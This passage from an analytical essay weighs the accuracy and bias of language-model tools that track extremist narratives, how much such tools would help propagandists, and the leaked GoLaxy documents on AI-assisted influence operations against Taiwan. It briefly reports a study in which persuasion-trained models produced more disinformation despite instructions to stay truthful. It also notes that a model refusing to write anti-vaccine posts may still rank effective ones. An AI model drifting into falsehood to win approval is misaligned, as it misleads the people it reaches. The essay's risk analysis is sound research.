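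Example posts helped much more when the task was to explain a word. With only the word and a definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With full instructions and ten posts, it got 90.3% right. It got only 73.5% of the Stormfront terms right with ten posts, probably because that forum's users rely more on acronyms and symbols. For example, nobody could work out from context that "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Context can also mislead, as with "Apache", which is a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten example posts for it were about actual helicopters.

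Newer tests still find similar mistakes, but they use other material, so they can't show how much better current models would do on these forums. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) reports that models often misread coded phrases from cybercrime communities when the phrases also had a plausible literal meaning or required local knowledge. One model thought "djs" referred to discounts, when it meant the Australian department store David Jones. Disguised spellings such as "m3th0d" caused less trouble when there was enough context.

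A slang glossary can help a model interpret extremist posts, but the model may still miss meaning that depends on a group's beliefs. In *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), a model without a glossary interpreted "roasties", an incel insult for women, as something women wear. It interpreted the word correctly when given a glossary definition, but still missed the point of a post mocking a woman for thinking she could be "fa" (forever alone). The mockery relies on the incel belief that women can always find a partner.

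Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave models a detailed list of the ways people disguise meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, accuracy was higher than with the best existing list by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6. The gains are useful but too small to suggest that a better list would solve the problem.

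People who have nothing to do with extremism also use in-group slang. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports that models given a queer slang term without context, such as "bear", tend to interpret it in its ordinary sense. Including the surrounding sentence usually fixes this, so a tool that judges whole conversations should make fewer mistakes than one that judges isolated words.

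### Searching where extremism is rare

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of extremist material than a platform does. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this problem by sampling from all 375 million public tweets posted during one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages. On average, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. Hate speech overlaps with extremist narratives enough to make these figures relevant, though the two are not the same.

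None of the classifiers achieved both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision. Many false alarms were profane or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, as journalists, researchers and victims of abuse often do.

Keyword searches failed in the same way, even with explicit phrases. The team searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, such as "kill all Jews" and "exterminate Muslims", and only 5 of the 90 matches were genuine violent hate speech.

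The classifiers were better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the average base rate, the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would contain about 145 hateful ones, or roughly 1 in 22. This is good enough for a moderator deciding what to read first, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI this way and leaving the decisions to people. It is far too inaccurate to justify opening files on everyone who wrote a high-scoring tweet, because about 3,055 of the 3,200 tweets would not be hateful.

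The wording of the definition and the choice of model also affect who gets flagged. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist text in Dolma, an open collection used to train language models. They had four models read 200,000 random documents, using Berger's definition of extremism, the UK government's, and one by the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every document that the others had flagged. The table shows how many documents each model flagged, with the number that survived the recheck in brackets:

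| Model | Berger | Schmid | UK government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

Under Berger's definition, Llama flagged more than four times as many documents as Gemma. It also flagged more documents under that definition alone than when it could use any of the three, which should not happen if it was applying the definitions consistently. The two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, disagreed much less. Even so, an agency could adopt a careful legal definition and still get very different lists of flagged documents depending on the software it bought.

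Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then closely read 30 of the documents that both Gemma and GPT-4o mini had flagged. Only 10 were extremist. Another 6 were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and 4 were news articles about extremism or terrorism. One argued against extremism and polarisation. Four were heated political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world, and Mattheis couldn't tell whether they were extremist without knowing more about the local context.

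The UK definition did best, with 5 extremist texts out of 10, against 3 for Schmid's and 2 for Berger's. Ten texts per definition are too few to rank them reliably. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 1 document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. They treat this as a minimum because they couldn't check the rejected documents for any that should have been flagged.

### Scoring people instead of posts

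Dangerous people are rarer than hateful posts, so a system that scores individuals has a harder task. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the British defence company QinetiQ that uses people's statements to estimate whether they are likely to become involved in extremism or terrorism. The team did the work in 2020 and 2021 with older language software. They trained and tested the system on 839 quotations from 48 people, including terrorists, politicians and Islamic campaigners against violence. It correctly identified 97% of the terrorist quotations and 95% of the others.

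Imagine using it on a million people, of whom 100 are terrorists. Suppose that each person gets one score and that the error rates for quotations also apply to people. The system finds 97 of the 100 terrorists. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900 people, which is 49,995. Of the 50,092 people flagged, about 1 in 516 is a terrorist. The general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

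where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the share of innocent people who are wrongly flagged. For half of the flagged people to be terrorists, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, or 1 innocent person in 10,000. A better model would help, but it would need to make about 500 times fewer false alarms.

The real error rate would probably be higher than 5%. The test used politicians' published quotations to represent the general public, and these are much tidier than arguments on a forum. The dataset also had only 28 terrorist quotations, so the 97% figure is uncertain.

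The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of posts a person writes. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of an innocent person's posts, independently of each other, someone with 100 posts would be almost certain to have at least one flagged. Lane and colleagues try to deal with this by using a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to follow a moving object from imprecise sensor readings, to combine a person's statements. They treat each statement as a noisy reading of the person's "state of mind". When they applied the filter to Osama bin Laden's quotations, the estimate stayed high after he began making terrorist statements, although most of his statements in that period were milder. The high estimate was right for bin Laden, but a false alarm about someone else could persist in the same way.

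The tracker also has a base rate built into it, taken from the dataset, in which 10.4% of the people were terrorists and 8.3% were extremists. In the team's data, extremist statements made up 0.7% of what moderate people said, 40.9% of what extremists said and 53.2% of what terrorists said. These figures make it possible to calculate what a single extremist statement indicates about the speaker. The second column below uses the imagined million people, with 1,000 extremists added:

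| The speaker is | With the dataset's mix of people | In the imagined million |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist | 58% | 0.7% |
| An extremist | 36% | 5.5% |
| Neither | 6% | 94% |

The two columns differ only in the mix of people. The statement is the same in both, and human raters have classified it correctly. A score calibrated on a collection of famous terrorists would therefore wrongly flag a great many people who once said something extreme.

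### Whose words the software misreads

These calculations assume that every innocent person is equally likely to be flagged, but researchers have found large differences between groups. Much of the evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which score how abusive a text seems. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this work. In a 2019 study, models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

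Some of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Tools can also wrongly flag words that name a group if those words appear mostly in abusive training examples. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found in 2021 that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists.

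Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open toxicity model still scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English on average. For "identity hate", the category closest to extremism, the scores were 8.8 times higher. These are average scores, so the number of people wrongly flagged would depend on the threshold an operator chose.

Large language models have related biases. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports tests of how strongly ten models from several parts of the world associated speakers of different dialects with negative adjectives. Nine models showed raised negative associations for African American English when the speaker was imagined as a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was imagined as a roommate. According to *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), Bui and colleagues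 found in 2025 that models were also more likely to link the German dialects Bavarian and Alemannic with negative adjectives. The audit of 200 posts was too small to show whether dialect affected the filter that Schneider and colleagues used.

Differences between languages are better documented, because Tonneau and colleagues measured detection directly. Detection was particularly poor for non-European languages. It was also worse for English than for several other European languages, even though English had more training data, so collecting more data may not be enough to close the gaps.

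There is less evidence on religion. Abid and colleagues reported in 2021 that large language models associated Muslims with violence, and Sadhu and colleagues found religious bias in model-generated Bengali text in 2025. Neither study measured how often a narrative tracker wrongly flags members of a given faith. QinetiQ's team included quotations from the Islamic anti-violence campaigners to keep the system from treating religious language as a sign of extremism, but they reported error rates by type of quotation, not by the speaker's religion.

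Unequal error rates are especially misleading when the base rate is low, because almost everyone on the list is innocent. Suppose 100,000 of the imagined million people write in a dialect that doubles their risk of a false flag from 5% to 10%. About 10,000 of them would be wrongly flagged, along with about 45,000 of the other 900,000. People who write in the dialect would make up 10% of the population but 18% of the false flags. Someone who trusted the list would conclude that they were twice as likely to be terrorists, even if there were no difference.

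## What would a propagandist gain from the same tools?

A propagandist can live with most of the errors that make tracking tools dangerous to innocent people. If a third of the posts in a cluster don't belong there, the rest still show which storyline people repeat and in what words. A tool could therefore be good enough for audience research long before it is good enough for police work. It is harder to say whether the research would win anybody over. The suspicion that it would rests on three claims:

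- Tracking shows which storylines are gaining, which audiences respond to them and where messages fall flat.
- A propagandist who knows this will choose better messages.
- Better messages change more minds.

Even if all of this is true, a propagandist may have other ways to get the same result. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what a misuser could already do by other available means.

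### What a share count measures

Tracking software is better at showing which storylines are growing than how audiences respond, because it counts posts and forwards, and people often forward things they already believe. According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, liking a message and changing one's mind often go together, but making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. People who read without posting don't appear in the data, and they may be the ones a propagandist most wants to reach.

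Failure is even harder to detect. A slogan that nobody forwards may have failed to interest a large audience or never reached one, and the analyst can't tell which unless the platform also publishes how many people saw it. The clustering step would also probably treat a new slogan as noise until it had caught on.

### Choosing between messages

Propagandists know their own narratives, but they may not know which version will persuade an outsider. Professionals are bad at judging this. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked 1,524 people who work in politics to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages. Their predictions were barely better than chance, and no better than those of members of the public.

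Bad guesses matter only if some messages work much better than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. In races below presidential level, the average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, it moved them by 0.8 points. The standard deviation, which measures how much the adverts' effects varied, was roughly half the average effect, so adverts 50% more persuasive than average were common.

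No rule of thumb would have identified the more effective messages. The study tested theories about negative tone, emotion, new facts and testimonials, and found at best limited support for any of them. Features associated with stronger effects in 2018 no longer were in 2020. This favours anyone who can get fresh feedback quickly and cheaply, which language models can help provide.

In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for the people in such experiments. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 answer the survey questions as many different imagined Americans, some shown the message and some not. The predicted effect was the difference between the two groups'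 average answers. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

An expanded version later appeared in *Nature*. The correlations remained high for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. They also remained high when open-weight models made the predictions. They were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects, which it predicted to be about twice as large as they were. That is a serious flaw for a scientist, but it matters less to a propagandist, who mainly needs to know which slogan to use.

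The value of a good ranking also depends on how much the messages differ. Suppose someone picks the most promising of *n* messages. If predicted and true effects both follow bell curves, the expected gain over an average message is

$$\text{gain}=r\,k_n\,\sigma$$

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and true effects, *σ* is the standard deviation of the true effects, and *k<sub>n</sub>* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* messages typically lies above the average. For ten messages, *k* is about 1.54. The table applies this to the two extremes in the campaign archive:

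| | 2018 races below presidential level | 2020 presidential race |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Gain with perfect foresight (*r* = 1) | 2.3 points | 0.46 points |
| Gain with *r* = 0.85 | 2.0 points | 0.39 points |
| Gain with *r* = 0.3 | 0.7 points | 0.14 points |

The row for 0.85 probably overstates the gain. GPT-4 reached that correlation across experiments on many subjects, and it should be harder to tell apart ten versions of one message than to tell a strong experiment from a weak one. But even the correlation in the bottom row would improve an average advert by nearly a third in 2018 and by about a sixth in 2020.

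The *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model may refuse to write an anti-vaccine post and still help someone find the most effective ones in a collection of existing posts. A narrative tracker produces such a collection, sorted by storyline.

It's doubtful, though, that the predictions would be as accurate for an extremist audience. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) looked at experiments on real-world behaviour rather than surveys. GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of about 78% of the 319 published experiments, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it was less accurate for studies on gender and for non-Western settings. Simulated people also tend to give less varied answers than real ones and to generalise poorly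 to new situations, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 preprint, calls them an unreliable substitute for human subjects.

Members of a white supremacist forum differ greatly from a representative sample of Americans. A model that misinterprets "roasties" as something women wear would also simulate an incel reader poorly. Current models are much better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and they may simulate such readers better too, but their general ability isn't evidence that they do.

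### Learning from feedback

A propagandist could learn from the reactions of a real audience instead of simulating one. The best evidence that this can work comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much each possible reply will change the other person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

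This raised the average change of opinion produced by Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 percentage points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. For models that AI companies had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

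The reward model learned from what participants said they believed before and after talking to the chatbot. A narrative tracker doesn't collect such data, so someone working from its output would have to train on signs of approval instead, such as shares or the reactions of a simulated audience.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the simulated version. Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty imagined people, all played by GPT-4o mini, then chose between pairs of messages and explained their choices. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the explanations. The table compares that version with the untrained models. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages contained disinformation.

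| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gains are modest, and the simulated audience that judged the final messages was the same kind used to train the models. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). These results don't show that the pitches changed anyone's mind, or that real voters would respond as the simulated audience did.

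Disinformation rose in three of the four rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest rise, reported as 188.6%, was in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract is a little misleading about elections because it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen, trained with a different method. The results suggest that a campaigner who only wants more approval could end up with more falsehoods without asking for them, which is no drawback for a propagandist who doesn't care about the truth.

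The claim that tracking leads to better messages has the weakest evidence of the three. The campaigns learned from randomised surveys, the reward model from measured changes of opinion, and El and Zou's models from simulated voters. None of them used data on who was sharing what. These experiments show that good feedback improves the choice of message, but they didn't test whether share counts are good feedback.

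### Do better messages change more minds?

There is much more evidence that AI can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how chatbots and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds affected support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. Part of the difference may come from the format, since a typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot.

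Chatbots are also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had voted on which issues to argue and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The chatbots changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

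Most of the chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of a human's messages, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

This is bad news in general, but it weakens the case against tracking tools. The chatbots persuaded people by producing a flood of claims, and nobody had to tell them first which narratives the audience favoured. Anyone who wants this kind of persuasion can get most of it from the chatbot alone. The approach doesn't work with every model, however. Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling a model to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models considerably less persuasive.

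The effects also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants after five to ten months. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close election. But to keep the full effect, a propagandist would need to keep talking to the same people, who would have to want to continue. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

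Extremists usually want people to act as well as change their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on both behaviour and attitudes. In a test with a charity, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The team also notes from earlier research that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Donating part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller step than joining a violent movement.

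### How much tailoring adds

A propagandist could still use knowledge of the audience to fit the message to the reader, which political scientists call microtargeting, but this helps very little in most of the large experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some of their models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words, and in other versions added nine personal details such as age, gender and party. Across all versions, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. This is strong evidence because the models had better information about each person than a tracker could usually extract from a few posts.

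Smaller studies have produced similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear gain from tailoring the messages or letting people reply to the AI.

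The main evidence on the other side concerns personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports four studies in which people found political adverts slightly more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The researchers estimate that better matching would win over about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But they calculated this from people's own ratings of how persuasive an advert was, a weaker measure than a change of opinion. A warning label may not help much. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that matched adverts kept their advantage even when a pop-up told people about the targeting.

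These studies fixed the issue and varied how the advert or chatbot argued about it. A tracker is more useful for choosing the issue. Its user might learn that people in one town are angry about a stabbing and people in another about a closed hospital, and raise a different subject in each. That could help a propagandist more than adjusting an argument to a reader's age or personality, or it could add nothing to what they would learn from the local news, and the experiments on tailoring can't settle which.

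### Reach

A message's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its effect on each of them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people reached varies far more than the effect on each person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

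Suppose a message changes the minds of 1% of the people who see it, and better wording would raise this to 1.5%. Someone with 2,000 readers would then win over 30 people instead of 20. If they instead found one channel willing to forward the original message to 100,000 people, they would win over 1,000.

If that argument is right, the most useful part of a tracking report for a propagandist may be the list of channels that spread a storyline, rather than the most forwarded wording. Experiments that pay people to read a message can't measure how useful such a list is, because every participant is shown the message. This also makes it hard to dismiss the risk on the grounds that tailoring messages has small effects.

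### Who would gain most

A state agency probably gains the least for its size, because it can already buy commercial audience analytics, commission surveys and hire people who speak the language. But a better message is worth more to an agency, which can pay to show it to millions. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues reached the same conclusion about election campaigns. In their simulations, it made sense to spend more than 10% of a media budget on testing adverts, and the benefit went mainly to campaigns that could afford to run the best ones widely. A 50% improvement to an agency's large operation could do more harm than everything a small group publishes.

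Language models would help such an agency most in countries where few of its staff speak the language, because the models can read and summarise posts every day that the staff can't read. The gain would be smallest where dialect and local slang matter most, since the models misread them, and GPT-4's predictions were less accurate outside the West.

A lone activist gains the most in ability because they start with almost nothing. One person with rented hardware can now sort a million posts. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how much of the writing one person could automate with small models on consumer hardware. Four models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight invented characters, two of them far right and two far left. One of the four, a Qwen model, also checked whether each reply, including its own, stayed in character.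 The instructions for a character affected the results more than the choice of model did, and the replies became more extreme when the models had to answer a counter-argument.

Olejnik concludes that individuals can automate propaganda, and that seems right for producing it. But the experiment didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, and no human judged them. An activist with no followers would still need to find an audience, and platforms can remove accounts that post faster than a human could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention the same barrier. They also suggest, more hopefully, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners, who may well include the activist with the tracking tool, compete with richer opponents.

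A violent group is the hardest case to judge. It knows its followers, so it would learn little from a report on its own channels. It would learn more from a report on people outside the movement who share one of its grievances, such as the residents who complained that the council had told them nothing about asylum seekers. A political campaign can pay a polling company to find such people and test messages on them. Few companies would knowingly do that for a terrorist organisation, so software the group can run itself would provide a service it couldn't easily buy.

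The large experiments provide almost no evidence about whether this would bring in recruits, because they measure average changes among ordinary adults, and a violent group can gain recruits without changing the average reader's views. Suppose its usual message recruits 1 reader in 10,000 and a better one recruits 2. Recruitment would double, which could be disastrous. But in an experiment with 77,000 people split evenly between the two messages, about 4 people would join after reading the first and about 8 after reading the second, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

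## Has anyone been found using narrative tracking for propaganda?

Yes, but the best-documented case involves a company that works for a government, not an extremist group. GoLaxy, a data and AI company in Beijing, tracked political narratives in Taiwan before the 2024 election and recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters. The evidence comes from 399 pages of internal documents that two Vanderbilt University academics, Goldstein and Benson, made public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Violent extremists use AI to make propaganda, and some use it to plan attacks, but there is almost no public evidence that they use it to study audiences.

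### A company that sold monitoring first

GoLaxy grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 2009 it was selling a "Public Opinion Monitoring System" to government and corporate clients, as Ohlberg (2026) found in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study of the Chinese companies that do this work. GoLaxy's advertising used the 2008 Sanlu contaminated milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis its system could help contain.

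In China, an official's career can suffer if public anger gets out of hand. In 2016, a central government directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbreaks of public anger. Police forces, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy monitoring services routinely. Many vendors also offered ways to respond, including software for managing the people whom the authorities employ or recruit to post comments. One product, "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points and coordinate when and where the comments appear.

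A colleague sent Goldstein a link to the documents in April 2025. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted chunks of the Mandarin text into a language model to find out what the documents were. Benson, who speaks Mandarin, was sceptical at first. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked the documents, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

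### One system for watching, choosing and posting

In the documents, GoLaxy promotes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which has nothing to do with the camera brand. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes its four parts, drawing on an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a civil society group in Taipei:

1. Monitoring software gathers each day's political events from many platforms, measures how much attention each narrative is getting, and follows the political stance of major media outlets and social media accounts.
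2. A second component picks out the people who matter most in a debate.
3. AI tools write text for specific audiences and rewrite drafts in several styles.
4. Operators use a central dashboard to make hundreds of fake accounts post, comment and repost on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms.

The first two parts do much the same work as the tools researchers use to track extremist narratives. A civil society group would stop there and write a report, but GoLaxy's design passes the results to people and software that write and post messages.

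GoLaxy says it collects tens of millions of items from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. The Facebook figure is surprisingly low, given how popular the site is in Taiwan. If it is right, GoLaxy could track opinion in China much better than in Taiwan, one of its main foreign targets.

### Taiwan

The Taiwan files contain the clearest example of narrative tracking. A "Taiwan Online Public Opinion Weekly Report" covers 634,448 posts and replies from 25 November to 1 December 2023, about six weeks before the presidential and legislative elections. It compares the narratives of the three main parties and notes when a candidate suddenly got more media coverage. It also follows attacks on two vice-presidential candidates and their responses, and assesses how these exchanges swayed voters, according to the Taipei Times.

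That assessment is somewhat doubtful because the data doesn't include voters who didn't post. The counts and comparisons are more believable because they depend only on the posts.

The New York Times found in the documents that, in December 2023, GoLaxy recommended specific messages that it or others could use to exploit differences in Taiwanese opinion. This is the strongest evidence in this case that narrative tracking fed into propaganda. But the documents don't show whether anyone posted the messages, or whether they worked better than messages a propagandist would have written without the report. Former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort was effective. The Democratic Progressive Party, which China opposes, stayed in power but in a weaker position.

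GoLaxy also built a database with detailed profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for each person in Taiwan. The registration records came from databases closed to the public. GoLaxy's database also covers 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, 13,000 religious groups and almost 24,000 civic organisations.

A "knowledge graph", a database of things and the relationships between them, links the parties to their leaders, offices and attitudes towards China. Users can search it for politicians from the "pan-green" camp, the Democratic Progressive Party and its allies, who lead campaigns against China in a given place. The resulting list is useful to a propagandist looking for a local opponent to discredit, but a diplomat might want it for ordinary reasons.

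Another project was meant to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" groups, with at least 1,000 important people in each. The swing group would probably be the most useful for persuasion, because its members haven't settled on a side. However, the quota would give analysts a reason to fill each group, whether or not that many people belonged in it.

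A related project was meant to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences. It called for at least 100 virtual characters that could hold scripted conversations in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. The Taipei Times reports that GoLaxy created these characters, while The Online Citizen describes the project as a plan. The difference matters because specifying 100 characters is much easier than making them convincing.

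### Hong Kong, mainland China and the United States

GoLaxy's work on Hong Kong dates from around 2020, when China imposed a national security law on the territory. The company claims it filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to The New York Times, the documents also show GoLaxy pushing narratives that played down public opposition to the law.

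If reach matters more than wording, a propagandist benefits from narrowing a large population to a few influential people. The result is also a list of the people a government might most want to silence.

GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for the Chinese government's strict COVID-19 policy, in an attempt to build support for the policy in mainland China. This doesn't seem to have made much difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change the policy. It's one of the few episodes in which outsiders can compare the company's effort with a later result.

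The American material is mostly lists of people. GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and those named in the documents are all Republicans. It also says it tracks more than 2,000 political and public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard covering every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. One of these accounts may be based on a misreading of the number 117.

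The documents don't show how detailed the American profiles are or what GoLaxy did with them. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. Any embassy or lobbying company might also keep a list of politicians and their views.

### How much of it was real?

GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or to elections, and was "not affiliated with any government agency or organization". It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect data on US officials.

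The claim of independence is hard to believe. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) used corporate records to show that government entities own almost a third of the company. Its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker, and the two companies have shared executives. The documents list clients that include the office in charge of Chinese policy on Taiwan and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against the island. Former US officials said American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. After reporters contacted GoLaxy, it removed references to its national security work from its website.

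None of this proves that GoPro worked as advertised. Some of the pages are pitch material, apparently for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom the company had good reason to impress. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, points out that businesses have to market and finance such systems and bid for contracts. GoLaxy's claim that its system had "already produced certain political effects" is consistent with marketing, since it is too vague to check.

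Goldstein and Benson took the documents as proof of a working system, and wrote in an essay for The New York Times that AI-driven propaganda was already operational. Benson later argued that cost, scale and human labour had limited propaganda, and that GoLaxy "showed those limits no longer apply", according to Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025). But The New York Times couldn't tell from the same documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically.

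The documents suggest that the limits still applied. GoLaxy struggled to create convincing fake people on platforms such as Facebook, and it was short of money. To avoid detection, it planned to have each persona post from one device with a stable internet address and keep to the hours of one time zone. Ohlberg points out that these precautions make coordinated accounts harder to detect but the operation harder to expand.

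Doublethink Lab identified only four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran, far fewer than the hundreds in the company's pitch. Two of the four had GoLaxy engineers among their followers or friends. Ohlberg reports that researchers found the accounts in the company's files were at an early stage of development and showed no signs of sophisticated campaigns. Many more accounts could exist undetected, since good fake accounts are meant to escape notice.

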